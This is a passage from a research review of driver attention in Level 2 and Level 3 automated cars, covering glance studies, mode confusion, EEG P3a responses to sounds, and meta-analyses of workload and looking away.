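For privacy reasons, Liu and colleagues had no usable film of the traffic, so they used the car's speed as a substitute. When the speed varied more within a minute, drivers looked up more often and for longer. The effect on how often they looked up is larger than the paper suggests. It reports 0.34 extra glances per minute when the standard deviation of speed is 10 km/h higher, but the model uses a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient of 0.34 means about 40% more glances. Each glance also lasted about 0.1 seconds longer for every extra 1 km/h of variation.

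Average speed had little effect on how long drivers looked up. Their looks were only 0.03 seconds longer for every 10 km/h decrease in speed. In manual driving, people tend to pick up their phones when traffic is slow or stationary. Liu and colleagues found no such pattern in Level 3 driving, perhaps because the car did the driving at any speed.

People reading a phone may look up because they feel the car brake, or because they notice busier traffic out of the corner of their eye. The data cannot separate these two explanations. If drivers respond to the motion, a car that brakes very smoothly would remove a useful cue, and its drivers might know less about the traffic when a take-over request comes. Researchers could test this by having a wizard drive the same route both smoothly and abruptly.

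The experiment is less informative about how many people would take their eyes off the road. Liu and colleagues suggest that 32 of 79 participants, about 40%, were willing to do another task for at least a minute. But they discarded most of the videos because the automation had not been on for long enough, so some of the other 47 participants may never have had enough time to do one. The researchers had also encouraged participants to read or use a phone on the last of their three drives. Even so, in 57 of the 129 videos they examined closely, the driver did no other task.

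### Examiners who kept watching

Participants in Bazilinskyy and colleagues' experiment hardly looked away. Eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners, used a simulated Level 3 system for traffic jams in November 2024. They sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and thought aloud. In sessions averaging 73 minutes, they received 88 take-over requests and took control another 43 times without one, often because the car was leaving a large gap or holding up other traffic.

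The assessors kept checking the lanes around them, with a few exceptions, such as one who briefly looked at a phone. When a request came, they usually pressed the buttons first and looked for the reason afterwards. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that experts treat Level 3 like Level 2, and therefore question whether Level 3 drivers can really disengage.

The instructions weaken that conclusion, because the researchers told participants that their main task was to monitor the system and take over whenever they thought it necessary. Participants also had to notice motorway exits themselves, because the system did not follow the navigation. Having to describe the traffic aloud also makes people watch it more closely. The experiment shows how experts supervise such a system when asked to, but not whether they would do so in their own cars.

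Differences in instructions may explain much of the disagreement between the road experiments:

| Experiment | Drivers' instructions | How much they looked away |
|---|---|---|
| Pipkorn and colleagues | Not responsible while the automation is on; free to bring a phone or magazine | 38% of off-road glances over 2 s |
| Omozik and colleagues | No need to monitor, but assess the manoeuvres | Longest look in a minute: median of 4 s at most |
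| Liu and colleagues | Free to do anything on the first drive; encouraged to do another task on the last | At least 32 of 79 did another task for over a minute |
| Bazilinskyy and colleagues | Monitor the system and think aloud | Rarely |

A buyer gets a different set of instructions, from a manual, a salesperson and the car's own display, and may not remember them.

### Three modes in one car

The driver of a Level 3 car also has to keep track of which mode is on. In a road study by Kim and colleagues, participants used manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3 in the same car, another modified Volvo XC90. The drives took place in Gothenburg in September 2022.

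The 16 participants commuted by car, regularly used adaptive cruise control and had no connection with the car industry. For about 45 minutes, they could use a hands-on Level 2 system whenever they liked. On certain stretches, the car also offered Level 3 for about two minutes at a time. One button switched Level 2 on and off, and a long press on two buttons did the same for Level 3. Braking also switched Level 2 off. For safety reasons, participants were to use only the buttons at Level 3 and not brake or steer.

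| What drivers did | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched Level 2 off by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to switch Level 3 on where it was not available | 19 | 4 or 15 |
| Took their hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Did not know which mode was on after a take-over | 3 | 3 |

Kim and colleagues give both four and 15 as the number of drivers who tried to use Level 3 where it was not available. These attempts did little harm because the car stayed in the mode it was in.

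Strictly, mode confusion means being wrong about which mode is on. Kim and colleagues also apply the term to drivers who know the mode but not what it requires of them. The clearest cases of strict mode confusion came after take-overs. Two of the three confused drivers had been using Level 2 before Level 3 and expected the car to return to it, but the car switched to manual driving. A driver with that expectation may hold the wheel loosely, believing the car is still steering.

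Similarly, drivers who switched Level 2 off by accidentally touching a pedal noticed only after a while. They did not understand why it had happened, so some did it again. One said, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to." Kim and colleagues cite an earlier road study by Wilson and others in which drivers often realized the automation was off only because the car did not slow down when they expected it to. Drivers in that study missed an accidental deactivation even though it came with a sound.

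The hands-off episodes at Level 2 are harder to interpret. In two of the 11 cases, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, as if to test whether the car would steer. In the other nine, drivers took their hands away completely. They may have believed Level 3 was on, known it was Level 2 but forgotten that it required their hands, or carried over a habit from the Level 3 stretch a few minutes earlier. The video looks the same in each case, but asking drivers at that moment which mode was on and what they had to do in it would separate these explanations.

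Mistaking one driving mode for another is more dangerous when drivers overestimate the automation. Drivers who treat Level 2 as Level 3, or manual driving as Level 2, fail to do driving tasks that the car isn't doing either. Those who treat Level 3 as Level 2 keep their hands on the wheel unnecessarily, as three participants did, and lose only some comfort.

The study had no comparison group with only one level of automation, so it cannot show that offering several levels caused the errors. In an experiment by Feldhütter and others, cited by Kim and colleagues, drivers who switched between Level 2 and Level 3 made more mode errors than those who had only Level 2.

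Better displays may help a little. Participants tried two designs, one with a large picture of hands on a wheel at Level 2 and one with a small icon. They took their hands off the wheel four times with the picture and seven times with the icon, but with only five drivers, this difference could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues argue that displays alone cannot solve the problem, and that the car should always follow the same rule when it changes mode. Any rule will still surprise some drivers, because their expectations differ. In a survey the paper cites, drivers preferred to return to manual driving after a take-over request, while two drivers on the road expected Level 2.

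All three cases of confusion after a take-over occurred at the first request, so people seem to learn the rule quickly. But an owner who uses Level 3 once a month may have to learn it again each time. Uncertainty about the mode may also be one reason the Gothenburg drivers in Pipkorn and colleagues' experiment looked at the instrument cluster so often after a request.

### From prototypes to cars people own

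Bazilinskyy and colleagues recommend studying drivers in Level 3 cars that people can buy, over longer periods and outside an experiment.

Owners might behave considerably differently from the Gothenburg drivers, partly because of speed. A 2022 amendment to United Nations rules allows Level 3 lane-keeping systems to operate at up to 130 km/h if they can change lanes while bringing the car to a safe stop. The BMW and Mercedes systems had lower limits, so their owners used them mainly in dense traffic. Speed changes made drivers look up in the prototype that Liu and colleagues studied, and they are frequent in stop-and-go traffic. Owners may therefore check the road more often in a jam than the Gothenburg drivers did on an open ring road. But they may also check less often, because nobody is observing them and they have been through the same jam many times.

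Putting cameras in a few dozen owners' cars for several months would help settle this, as it has for Level 2. Researchers could compare how drivers respond to their first and fiftieth take-over requests, and measure whether drivers still look at the display before the road. They would also need to record which mode the driver had used before Level 3, because the riskiest mistake in the study by Kim and colleagues depended on that mode.

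## Brain responses to sounds during automated driving

A camera can record where a driver looks, but not how fully the driver takes in a horn, siren or warning tone. Several teams have therefore played sounds to people in simulators and real cars while recording the brain's response through electrodes on the scalp. Their results conflict. Unexpected sounds produced a larger response during automated driving than during manual driving in a Dutch simulator, but a smaller one on a German test track.

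### From a sound to a number

The brain's response to a single sound measures only a few millionths of a volt (microvolts, or µV), and the background activity in the EEG is usually several times larger. Researchers therefore play many sounds, cut out the stretch of recording that follows each one, and average the stretches. The response survives because it comes at the same time after every sound. The background has no such fixed timing, so most of it cancels out:

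noise left in the average = noise in one stretch ÷ √(number of sounds)

If the background EEG varies by about 10 µV, averaging the responses to 90 sounds still leaves about 1 µV of noise. On the German test track, responses during manual and automated driving differed by about 0.5 µV. Researchers can detect a difference of that size in a group of drivers, but not reliably in one driver on one trip.

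Most of these experiments use an oddball task with three kinds of sound: a tone that makes up most of the series, an occasional tone of a different pitch, and occasional "novel" sounds such as a laugh, a barking dog or a helicopter. In the passive version, listeners ignore all the sounds. In the active version, they press a button only for the rarer tone.

Figalová and colleagues describe three stages in the brain's response to a novel sound. After 100 to 150 milliseconds, the brain detects the sound. Between about 250 and 400 milliseconds, it evaluates the sound, which produces the P3a, a positive wave over the front of the head. At 500 to 600 milliseconds, attention returns to whatever the person was doing. Researchers interpret a large P3a as a sign that the sound drew a lot of attention.

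Any sound produces some response, including the frequent tone. To isolate what the novel sounds add, researchers subtract one average from the other at each moment:

difference wave = average response to novel sounds − average response to the frequent tone

Researchers then average the difference wave over a short window around its peak. If the response to novel sounds averages 2.0 µV in that window and the response to the frequent tone averages 0.6 µV, the P3a is 1.4 µV. The mean is more reliable than the highest point of the wave, which random noise tends to push up.

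Sounds that require a response produce a different wave, the P3b, which comes later and is strongest towards the back of the head. Wester, Böcker and colleagues (2008), in *Event-related potentials and secondary task performance during simulated driving*, measured the P3a at 325 to 375 milliseconds and the P3b at 400 to 500. An unexpected horn is roughly the kind of sound that produces a P3a, while a take-over request that a Level 3 driver has agreed to answer is closer to the kind that produces a P3b. Many papers call both waves "P3" or "P300", so their results can seem more comparable than they are.

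### Larger responses in a simulated automated car

The Dutch research began with manual driving. Wester and colleagues played sounds to 20 people both while they kept a simulated car in the middle of a winding, empty road and while they were not driving. Ten of them ignored the sounds, and their P3a was clearly smaller while they drove. The other ten pressed a button for the rarer tone. Their P3a also fell, but not significantly, and their P3b did not fall significantly either.

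The researchers attributed the smaller P3a to competition for limited capacity, with steering leaving less for irrelevant sounds. They also suggested that this protects the driver from distraction, so a smaller P3a is not necessarily bad for safety. Scheer, Bülthoff and Chuang later found the same reduction during driving in a 2016 experiment on the demands of steering.

If steering reduces the response, automation should restore it. Van der Heiden, Janssen and colleagues tested this with 18 students at a desktop simulator in *Susceptibility to audio signals during autonomous driving* (2018). In the manual condition, the students drove a short route that included a motorway. In the automated condition, they watched a video of an experimenter driving the same route. In the stationary condition, they looked at a still picture of the road. They kept their hands on the steering wheel throughout.

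| Condition | P3a | Compared with stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 10.3 µV | |
| Automated | 7.8 µV | 24% smaller |
| Manual | 6.2 µV | 40% smaller |

The P3a was about 26% larger in automated than in manual driving, as the competition account predicts. It was still smaller than in the stationary condition, so Van der Heiden and colleagues advised caution about relying on sounds to hand back control.

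The difference between automated and manual driving was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). The automated condition also imitated automation poorly, because the students were watching a video. Like passengers, they could not intervene, and they faced no possible failures or take-over requests. A Level 2 driver who has to watch for errors could have less attention to spare.

Half the students pressed a button when they heard the rarer tone, and their P3a to the novel sounds averaged 9.6 µV, compared with 6.6 µV among those who ignored all the sounds. Van der Heiden and colleagues suggest that a regular listening task could keep drivers receptive to rare alerts. However, the evidence comes from two separate groups of nine people, and drivers would have to do the task for the whole trip, which might slow their reactions. The students took an average of 551 milliseconds to press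 the button in automated driving, 594 in manual driving and 545 when stationary, but these differences were not significant.

#### Adding a task to automated driving

A Level 3 driver will often be doing something else when a sound occurs. *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Auditory Susceptibility During Automated Driving* (Van der Heiden, Kenemans and colleagues, 2021) tested 24 people who did a word task during simulated automated driving. They heard a noun and either repeated it or came up with a matching verb, which is harder. The P3a was smaller when people did the task, but the harder version did not reduce it further.

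This is hard to reconcile with the idea that mental load is responsible, because more load should leave less capacity for the sounds. Janssen, Schutte and Kenemans (2024), in *Does level of cognitive load affect susceptibility?*, concluded that cognitive load does not affect the P3a. Hearing a word reduced it, most of all when people had to reply aloud, however simple the reply. They also found another brain wave that overlaps with the P3a and distorts its measurement, and they developed a filter to correct for it.

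An added task can therefore reduce the brain's response to unexpected sounds, but probably not because the task is mentally hard. If the 2024 result also holds in a car, dictating a short message could make a driver less responsive to a horn than silently working on a difficult problem would. The word tasks do not show what happens when drivers read or watch a film, which are more typical activities during Level 3 driving.

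### Smaller responses on a test track

Figalová and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments that included manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3 in a real car. They recruited 30 drivers aged 22 to 64 from the general public, none of whom had used driving automation. The car, a modified Volkswagen Golf, followed a stored route by GPS on a former military airfield at Renningen, near Stuttgart. It drove laps of about two kilometres, at 50 km/h on the straights and 20 km/h in the bends. A safety driver sat in the passenger seat.

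Each participant drove for about 17 minutes in each mode, and the researchers balanced the order. For Level 2, they told participants to supervise the car constantly and correct any failure. For Level 3, they told participants that the car would alert them in advance if they had to take over, and that they could otherwise relax. The car never issued a take-over request, and it drove identically in both modes apart from one error staged at Level 2.

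Participants wore a 32-electrode EEG cap and heard a sound through headphones about every 1.5 seconds. Each drive included 450 frequent tones, 90 rarer tones and 90 novel sounds, and the researchers told participants they could ignore them all. To measure the P3a, the researchers averaged the difference waves from all three modes, found that this average peaked at 354 milliseconds, and took the mean within 25 milliseconds of that peak. They chose this window from the combined data so that it could not favour one mode.

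| | Manual | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3a | 1.436 µV | 1.046 µV | 0.920 µV |
| Fall from manual | | 27.2% | 35.9% |
| Overall workload | 5.4 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Mental demand | 6.8 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| Physical demand | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Effort | 6.3 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.7 | 3.9 |

The workload figures are averages of the NASA-TLX ratings that drivers gave after each drive.

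The P3a was smaller at both Level 2 (p = 0.045) and Level 3 (p = 0.011) than in manual driving, contrary to both of the team's predictions. They had expected no difference between manual driving and Level 2, because supervising should be about as demanding as driving, and a larger response at Level 3, because the driver would have capacity to spare.

The percentages are imprecise. The statistical model, which allows for missing recordings, estimated that the response fell by 0.422 µV at Level 2 and 0.576 µV at Level 3, each with a standard error of about 0.21. The true fall could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to more than half of the manual response at Level 2, and from about 12% to 69% of it at Level 3. The researchers did not test Level 2 against Level 3. The two averages in the table differ by 0.126 µV, which is less than one standard error, so the table does not show that drivers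 responded less to sounds at Level 3 than at Level 2.

The voltages also cannot be compared with those from the Dutch simulator, because the Dutch team measured them relative to electrodes behind the ears and the German team relative to the average of all electrodes, which usually gives smaller values at the front of the head. Only comparisons within each experiment are meaningful.

#### Workload and the missed drift

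The team's predictions about workload did hold. Drivers rated Level 3 as significantly less demanding than Level 2 or manual driving, which they rated about the same. The paper gives the difference between manual driving and Level 3 as 3.5 points, but its averages for the six scales imply 2.4. The ratings were a rough measure, since even physical demand did not differ significantly between Level 2 and manual driving, although the car did the steering at Level 2. Drivers were also more frustrated at Level 2 than at Level 3, perhaps because they found it tedious to watch a car that nearly always drove correctly, or because they disliked its one mistake.

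That mistake came after about seven minutes, when the safety driver triggered a slow drift to the right on a straight section. Six of the 30 drivers did not correct it, and the safety driver steered back for them. Figalová and colleagues describe the error as undetected in these cases, but they could not ask the drivers at the time without disturbing the recording. Some may have noticed the drift and waited for the safety driver to deal with it, since they had little reason to hurry on an empty airfield. Even so, correcting such errors was their only task under Level 2, and they had been told to watch for them minutes earlier.

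The drift also made the Level 2 drive differ from the Level 3 drive in more than the driver's role. It reminded most drivers that the car could fail, which could have made them more alert for the remaining ten minutes.

Participants had no non-driving task in any mode. At Level 3, they sat and watched the car drive, whereas most owners would have picked up a phone. The 36% fall therefore applies to idle Level 3 drivers. The word-task experiments suggest that it could be larger in drivers who are talking.

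### Why automation might weaken the response

Competition for capacity cannot easily explain the test-track results. Drivers' average P3a was smallest at Level 3, which they rated as the easiest mode, but it should have been largest there if competition for capacity were the only influence. At Level 2, drivers may have underestimated how much effort supervising took, as Stapel and colleagues suspected of Tesla owners. That argument does not work for Level 3, where the researchers had told them to relax.

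Figalová and colleagues instead emphasise goal-driven attention. Manual drivers need to know what is happening around them, so their brains may give more weight to any sound from outside. Such sounds matter less to them once the car drives itself. The team cites Cahn and Polich (2009), who found that experienced meditators had a smaller P3a to distracting sounds while meditating. The P3a can therefore change even without a demanding task.

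But meditators are trying to let sounds pass, whereas Level 2 drivers are supposed to stay alert to their surroundings. If goals determined the response, responses at Level 2 should have stayed close to those in manual driving, at least among drivers who followed their instructions. The sounds, such as laughter played through headphones, were also irrelevant to driving in every mode. An experimenter could test this explanation by adding horns and tyre noise to the novel sounds. If the response depends on a sound's relevance to driving, automation should weaken it more for horns and tyre noise than for laughter.

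Participants may also have paid less attention to the sounds because they found the automation exciting. All of them were experienced drivers who had never been in a car that steered itself, and some said afterwards that the novelty could have affected them. If excitement explains the difference from manual driving, the difference should shrink during each drive and be small or absent in people who use automation every day. The researchers played the sounds in three blocks per drive and have published their data, so others could check whether the difference shrank from block to block.

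#### Simulator against real car

Figalová and colleagues attribute the conflict with earlier results mainly to the setting. As in the billboard experiment, steering a simulated car may be unusually demanding, which would reduce the response in manual driving, whereas steering a real car at 50 km/h around an empty airfield is easy. If they are right, the simulator results may not apply to real cars.

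The conflict, however, is between only two experiments, one with 18 students and one with 30 drivers. The team contrasts its findings with four earlier experiments, but by its own description only the 2018 one compared automated with manual driving. The others compared driving with not driving, varied the demands of steering or added a task to automated driving. The 2018 result and the Level 2 result were both barely significant, and either could be due to chance. The Level 3 result is somewhat stronger.

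These brain responses also seem to carry over from the laboratory to the road. Van der Heiden and colleagues cite Wester's doctoral thesis, in which the P3a fell during manual driving on the road as it had in the simulator. Protzak and Gramann (2018), in *Investigating Established EEG Parameter During Real-World Driving*, gave the same listening task to 15 people in a laboratory and 15 others driving a car at 40 km/h on a runway. Participants said a name aloud, and a supposed speech-recognition system repeated it. One time in five, it repeated only the last syllable. These errors produced a larger P300 than correct repetitions did in both settings, and the size of the difference did not vary significantly between them.

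The researchers had to discard 29% of the EEG segments recorded in the car, compared with 14% in the laboratory. They did not test automation, so their experiment does not settle which of the two conflicting results is right, but it does make it less likely that the test-track result comes merely from recording in a moving car.

#### A second simulator, with sounds that needed an answer

*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017) also used a simulator, but its result was closer to the one from the test track. The 20 participants, aged 22 to 34 and new to automation, sat in front of five screens showing a country road with light oncoming traffic. They made six drives of about five minutes each, three manually and three at Level 2, at different speeds. The researchers told them that the automation was not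 fully reliable, and the car did occasionally drift slightly within the lane.

This was an active task with two tones and no novel sounds. A tone played every second, and participants pressed a button on the steering wheel when they heard the higher one, which made up a fifth of the tones. The researchers measured the P3 to these target tones towards the back of the head, so it was the kind of P3 associated with sounds people have to respond to.

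The P3 brain response was smaller at Level 2 than in manual driving, and participants rated Level 2 as less mentally demanding. But they responded to the tones equally well in both modes, with more than 98% correct and reaction times of about 0.37 seconds. An earlier brain response, linked to registering the sound, also did not differ between modes. Speed had no effect on any of the brain responses.

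This result counts against two of the explanations. If automation had freed capacity, participants could have used it for the tones, which were part of their task, and the P3 should have grown. The shift in goals that Figalová and colleagues propose does not fit the result well either, because the tones were equally important in both modes.

Solís-Marcos and colleagues suggest that underload made the brain response smaller by reducing either drivers' capacity or their effort. Their data cannot tell which. Button presses were unchanged, so the smaller response had no practical effect in this easy task. Underload is also consistent with the small P3a at Level 3 on the test track, where drivers reported the least effort. It fits the Level 2 results less well, because drivers rated Level 2 as no easier than manual driving.

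The way the researchers measured the wave could have exaggerated the effect. They took its highest point across several electrodes. Noise inflates this measure, and people who are steering probably produce more noise through their muscles and eye movements. The team removed much of this noise before the analysis, but a mean over a fixed time window would have been safer.

### Tired drivers and a missing result

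Automated driving could also weaken the response to sounds by making drivers drowsy. In the experiment by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, the P3 declined steadily over the six drives and participants felt increasingly sleepy, regardless of mode. The drives were too short to show much difference in sleepiness between manual driving and Level 2. Figalová and colleagues published the sleepiness ratings from the test track separately, in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*.

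Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues recorded longer drives in *Mind the road* (2025). In a simulator, 28 people each spent an hour driving manually and an hour supervising a Level 2 car, on a dark road with no scenery. The simulator kept the speed at 80 km/h in both modes, so manual driving meant only steering, against gusts of wind that could push the car more than a metre sideways. Participants pressed a button when one of the cars standing along the roadside stuck out into the lane, as in the vigilance experiments by Greenlee and colleagues.

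At Level 2, alpha power over the back of the head was about 55% higher than in manual driving, and theta and beta power over the front were moderately higher. Participants' eyes were also closed two to three times as much, starting in the first ten minutes. Theta power can rise with mental effort or fatigue, but fatigue is the more likely cause here because participants rated their workload lower at Level 2 and their eyelids were drooping.

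Participants did not rate themselves as significantly sleepier after the Level 2 drive, which suggests that drivers may not notice the early signs. Their performance did not suffer much either. They judged about 99% of the parked cars correctly in both modes, but the task was easy because each car stayed visible for 3.5 seconds. The Utah road drives showed no difference in alpha or theta power between manual driving and Level 2. Driving for an hour on a featureless dark road is probably much more tiring than driving on a busy interstate in daylight.

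Scanlon and colleagues designed the parked cars as a visual oddball task and planned to analyse the brain's response to them. They found no significant differences between the modes or over time, and removed that part from the study. The paper mentions this in two sentences, without figures. Responses to a hazard on the road may differ from responses to a sound, but the result still matters because other teams may have left out similar findings without saying so. If so, the published experiments could overstate how much automation changes these responses.

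| Experiment | Setting | What people responded to | Response compared with manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Heiden and colleagues (2018) | Simulator, video of a drive | Novel sounds, not to be answered | 26% larger |
| Figalová and colleagues | Test track, Level 2 | Novel sounds, to be ignored | 27% smaller |
| Figalová and colleagues | Test track, Level 3 | Novel sounds, to be ignored | 36% smaller |
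| Solís-Marcos and colleagues | Simulator, Level 2 | Tones that needed a button press | Smaller |
| Scanlon and colleagues | Simulator, Level 2 | Badly parked cars that needed a button press | No significant difference |

The two experiments that found smaller responses both used automation that drivers had to monitor in at least some drives, while the one that found larger responses used a video. This difference may explain the conflicting results better than the contrast between simulators and real cars. But it does not explain the Level 3 result, because those drivers did not have to monitor the car either. Testing the same people with the same sounds in all three modes, in both a simulator and a real car, would separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the driver's role.

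### Sirens, horns and take-over requests

A driver may still have heard a sound that produced a smaller P3a. Wester and colleagues found that the brain's early detection of a changed tone was no weaker during driving. In the experiment by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, people responded to nearly all the target tones at Level 2, even though their P3 was smaller.

Most drivers are therefore likely to notice a take-over request. It is loud, they know what it means, and they have agreed to respond to it. In the simulator experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, even drivers who had hardly watched the road looked up promptly at the warning. The P3a to sounds that people have been told to ignore does not reliably predict how they will react to such a signal. The smaller P3a in the Dutch students who ignored the sounds is also weak evidence for van der Heiden and colleagues' suggestion that people may respond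 less to optional alerts in a Level 4 car, because even an optional alert has a meaning for the person who hears it.

People can miss important alarms when their minds are very busy, which psychologists call inattentional deafness. In *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, participants under high mental load missed tones they were supposed to answer, and the size of a person's P300 correlated with how often they missed them. However, the researchers assumed they were measuring the P3b. Their participants were also overloaded, whereas a driver supervising a car on a quiet road has little to do, so the finding is more relevant to a Level 3 driver absorbed in difficult work.

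A siren is closer to the novel sounds, because drivers are not waiting for it, but it should be easier to notice. The sounds on the test track each lasted a third of a second, while a siren continues for many seconds, usually gets louder and comes from a direction. Drivers also know that a siren may require them to move over, whereas the researchers had told participants that the sounds were unimportant. Participants heard each of the 30 novel sounds nine times over the three drives, so the sounds were familiar by the end.

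Other differences could make real sounds harder to notice than those in the experiments. Headphones deliver a sound clearly at a fixed volume, while a real siren has to get through closed windows, road noise and perhaps the soundtrack of a film. A Level 3 driver could miss the siren because it is too faint to hear, regardless of attention. A horn blast from the next lane is probably the everyday sound most like those in the experiments, because it is brief and unexpected.

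A study on the test track could show whether a smaller P3a has practical consequences. Researchers could play a siren or a horn from loudspeakers beside the track once or twice per drive, while half the Level 3 drivers read or make a phone call. The drivers would not wear headphones, and researchers would measure how soon they look towards the sound or mention it. If the drivers with the smallest P3a in an earlier session were also the slowest to notice the sound, the P3a would be a useful measure of how well drivers stay aware of their surroundings. The Renningen team could already make a rougher check by comparing the P3a of the six drivers who did not correct the drift with that of the 24 who did.

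## Pooled results, and whether simulators predict the road

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies on a common scale, which reduces the influence of chance in small experiments. Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis of Level 2 driving included 41 studies from a May 2024 search, 19 on the road and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. Workload was about the same at Level 2 as in manual driving, but drivers looked away from the road more at Level 2 and did slightly more non-driving tasks.

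### The averages

The common scale is the standardised mean change:

standardised mean change = (average at Level 2 − average in manual driving) ÷ standard deviation

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Positive values in the table mean the measure was higher at Level 2. Vasta and Biondi use the opposite sign.

| Measure | Change at Level 2 | 95% confidence interval |
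|---|---|---|
| Workload, all measures | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Workload, questionnaires | −0.23 | −0.49 to 0.04 |
| Workload, bodily signals | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| Workload, performance on an added task | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Looking away, all measures | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Looking less at the road and mirrors | 0.62 | 0.16 to 1.08 |
| Looking more at the instrument panel | 0.66 | 0.44 to 0.87 |
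| Looking more at other places | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Non-driving tasks, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Non-driving tasks, simulators | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Non-driving tasks, road | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

A change of 0.51 means that the average driver at Level 2 looks away more than about 70% of drivers do in manual driving. Drivers need to look at the instrument panel to check the system, so some of this looking away is not inattention. The "other places" also include a wider spread of gaze, so the wide scanning that Louw and Merat observed counts as looking away. The drop in looks at the road and mirrors is the clearest sign of weaker supervision, though the size of the drop is uncertain.

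The gaze studies also differ from one another more than chance would explain. Q, a statistic used to test for such differences, was 114, when it should be about 36 if every study measured the same underlying effect. In one simulator experiment, by He and others, Level 2 drivers even spent more time than manual drivers looking at cues to what the traffic would do next.

Vasta and Biondi tested whether the results depended on the setting, the drivers' average age or the share of women in the sample. The table gives the p-values:

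| | Simulator or road | Average age | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Looking away | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Non-driving tasks | below 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.23 |

Looking away increased more in samples with fewer women. Vasta and Biondi call this a slight tendency, but if their coefficient of 0.014 is per percentage point, the effect would be 0.42 larger in a sample with 20% women than in one with 50%, a difference almost as large as the average effect. Because this compares 17 whole samples, and those with few women may differ in other ways, such as the car or the drivers' interest in technology, it does not show that men look away more than women.

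For non-driving tasks, the simulator and road averages differed widely (0.76 and 0.11). In Vasta and Biondi's tables, five of the seven road samples come from filming people's everyday driving for weeks or months, while the three simulator samples come from experiments that gave drivers something to do, such as using a DVD player. The gap may therefore have more to do with which activities were available to drivers than with the use of a simulator. The road average is also compatible with anything from no increase to a modest one. The search ended too early to include the 2026 analysis of four naturalistic datasets, which found more secondary tasks at Level 2.

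Small studies reported larger effects on workload and non-driving tasks, but not on gaze. Vasta and Biondi interpret this pattern as publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to leave null results unpublished. That would make the increase in non-driving tasks an overestimate. But they describe their test as using the absolute size of each effect. Small studies scatter further from zero by chance, so this test could suggest bias even if no results were missing.

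### Opposite effects within the workload average

The pooled estimate for workload has a narrow interval that excludes even a small average change. But it combines questionnaires, on which drivers tend to rate Level 2 as easier, with reaction times that suggest it is harder. Results differed clearly by type of measure (p < 0.001), so opposite effects offset each other in the average, though neither is large.

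Sometimes the same drivers show lower workload on one measure and higher workload on another. In the 2017 simulator experiment by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, 20 people rated Level 2 as less demanding, and their EEG showed a smaller response to the tones. Vasta and Biondi treat a large brain response as a sign of spare capacity, so under their interpretation the smaller response means higher workload. Solís-Marcos and colleagues had suggested that underload caused the smaller response, in which case both results indicate low demand.

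Nine of the ten performance measures were reaction times on the detection response task. The studies agree closely (Q was 2.9, and chance alone would give about 9), so drivers at Level 2 very probably respond slightly later, whether from effort or disengagement. An earlier review by de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, includes both faster and slower responses with automation. In one simulator experiment, drivers responded to arrows on the screen in 1.35 seconds with automation and 1.97 seconds without it. In another, they responded to a lamp in 1.73 seconds with automation and 1.06 seconds without it, and many complained of drowsiness.

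The questionnaire results vary far more than chance would produce (Q was 77 instead of about 16). According to Vasta and Biondi, one likely reason is that only some studies gave drivers an additional non-driving task. In the five studies with such a task in both modes, drivers rated Level 2 as clearly less demanding than manual driving (−0.58, interval −0.85 to −0.31). In the twelve studies without one, the ratings hardly differed (−0.06, interval −0.38 to 0.26). When the car takes over the steering, it relieves a driver who is also typing much more than one who is only driving. But Vasta and Biondi looked for this explanation after seeing how much the results varied, and it rests on few studies.

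In the review by de Winter and colleagues, automation seemed to make driving much easier. Average workload ratings were 43.5% of the maximum in manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% when the car both steered and controlled its speed. All 15 studies of such automation found lower ratings than in manual driving. Drivers also completed about 2.6 times as many tasks on a display in the car as in manual driving.

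Only three of the 37 studies that review pooled used real vehicles. It also put every system that steered and controlled speed into one category, whether or not the driver had to watch the road. Much of the relief may come from not having to supervise the system. The test-track experiment by Figalová and colleagues fits this explanation because its drivers rated Level 3, but not Level 2, as easier than manual driving.

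### Why drivers look away more when workload is unchanged

Vasta and Biondi suggest that when supervising leaves drivers with too little to do, they look around or pick up a phone until they are about as busy as when driving manually. Suppose driving manually takes up half of a person's capacity and supervising takes up a third. If the person fills the gap by browsing for music, a workload measure would show no change, even though they are watching the road less.

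The studies without an added task are evidence against this explanation. Drivers in these studies had few ways to keep busy, so if the explanation were right, they would have reported lower workload at Level 2, but on average they did not.

A simpler explanation is that steering forces drivers to look at the road, and Level 2 does the steering for them. De Winter and colleagues cite research showing that people who steer have to look at the road and make corrections at least every three seconds. Supervising doesn't force drivers to look that often, even if it takes as much effort as steering did.

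The two findings also come mostly from different drivers. According to Vasta and Biondi's tables, only four of the 41 studies measured both workload and where drivers looked in general, and one of these did not report its workload result fully enough to include. Two of the other three, both road experiments, found unchanged workload and more looks at the dashboard or touchscreen in the same drivers. The remaining study, in a simulator, found lower workload and a wider gaze.

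Researchers could test for self-regulation by having people supervise a Level 2 car with and without a phone in reach. If Vasta and Biondi are right, drivers' workload should be lower than in manual driving only when the phone is out of reach.

### The same task in a simulator and a car

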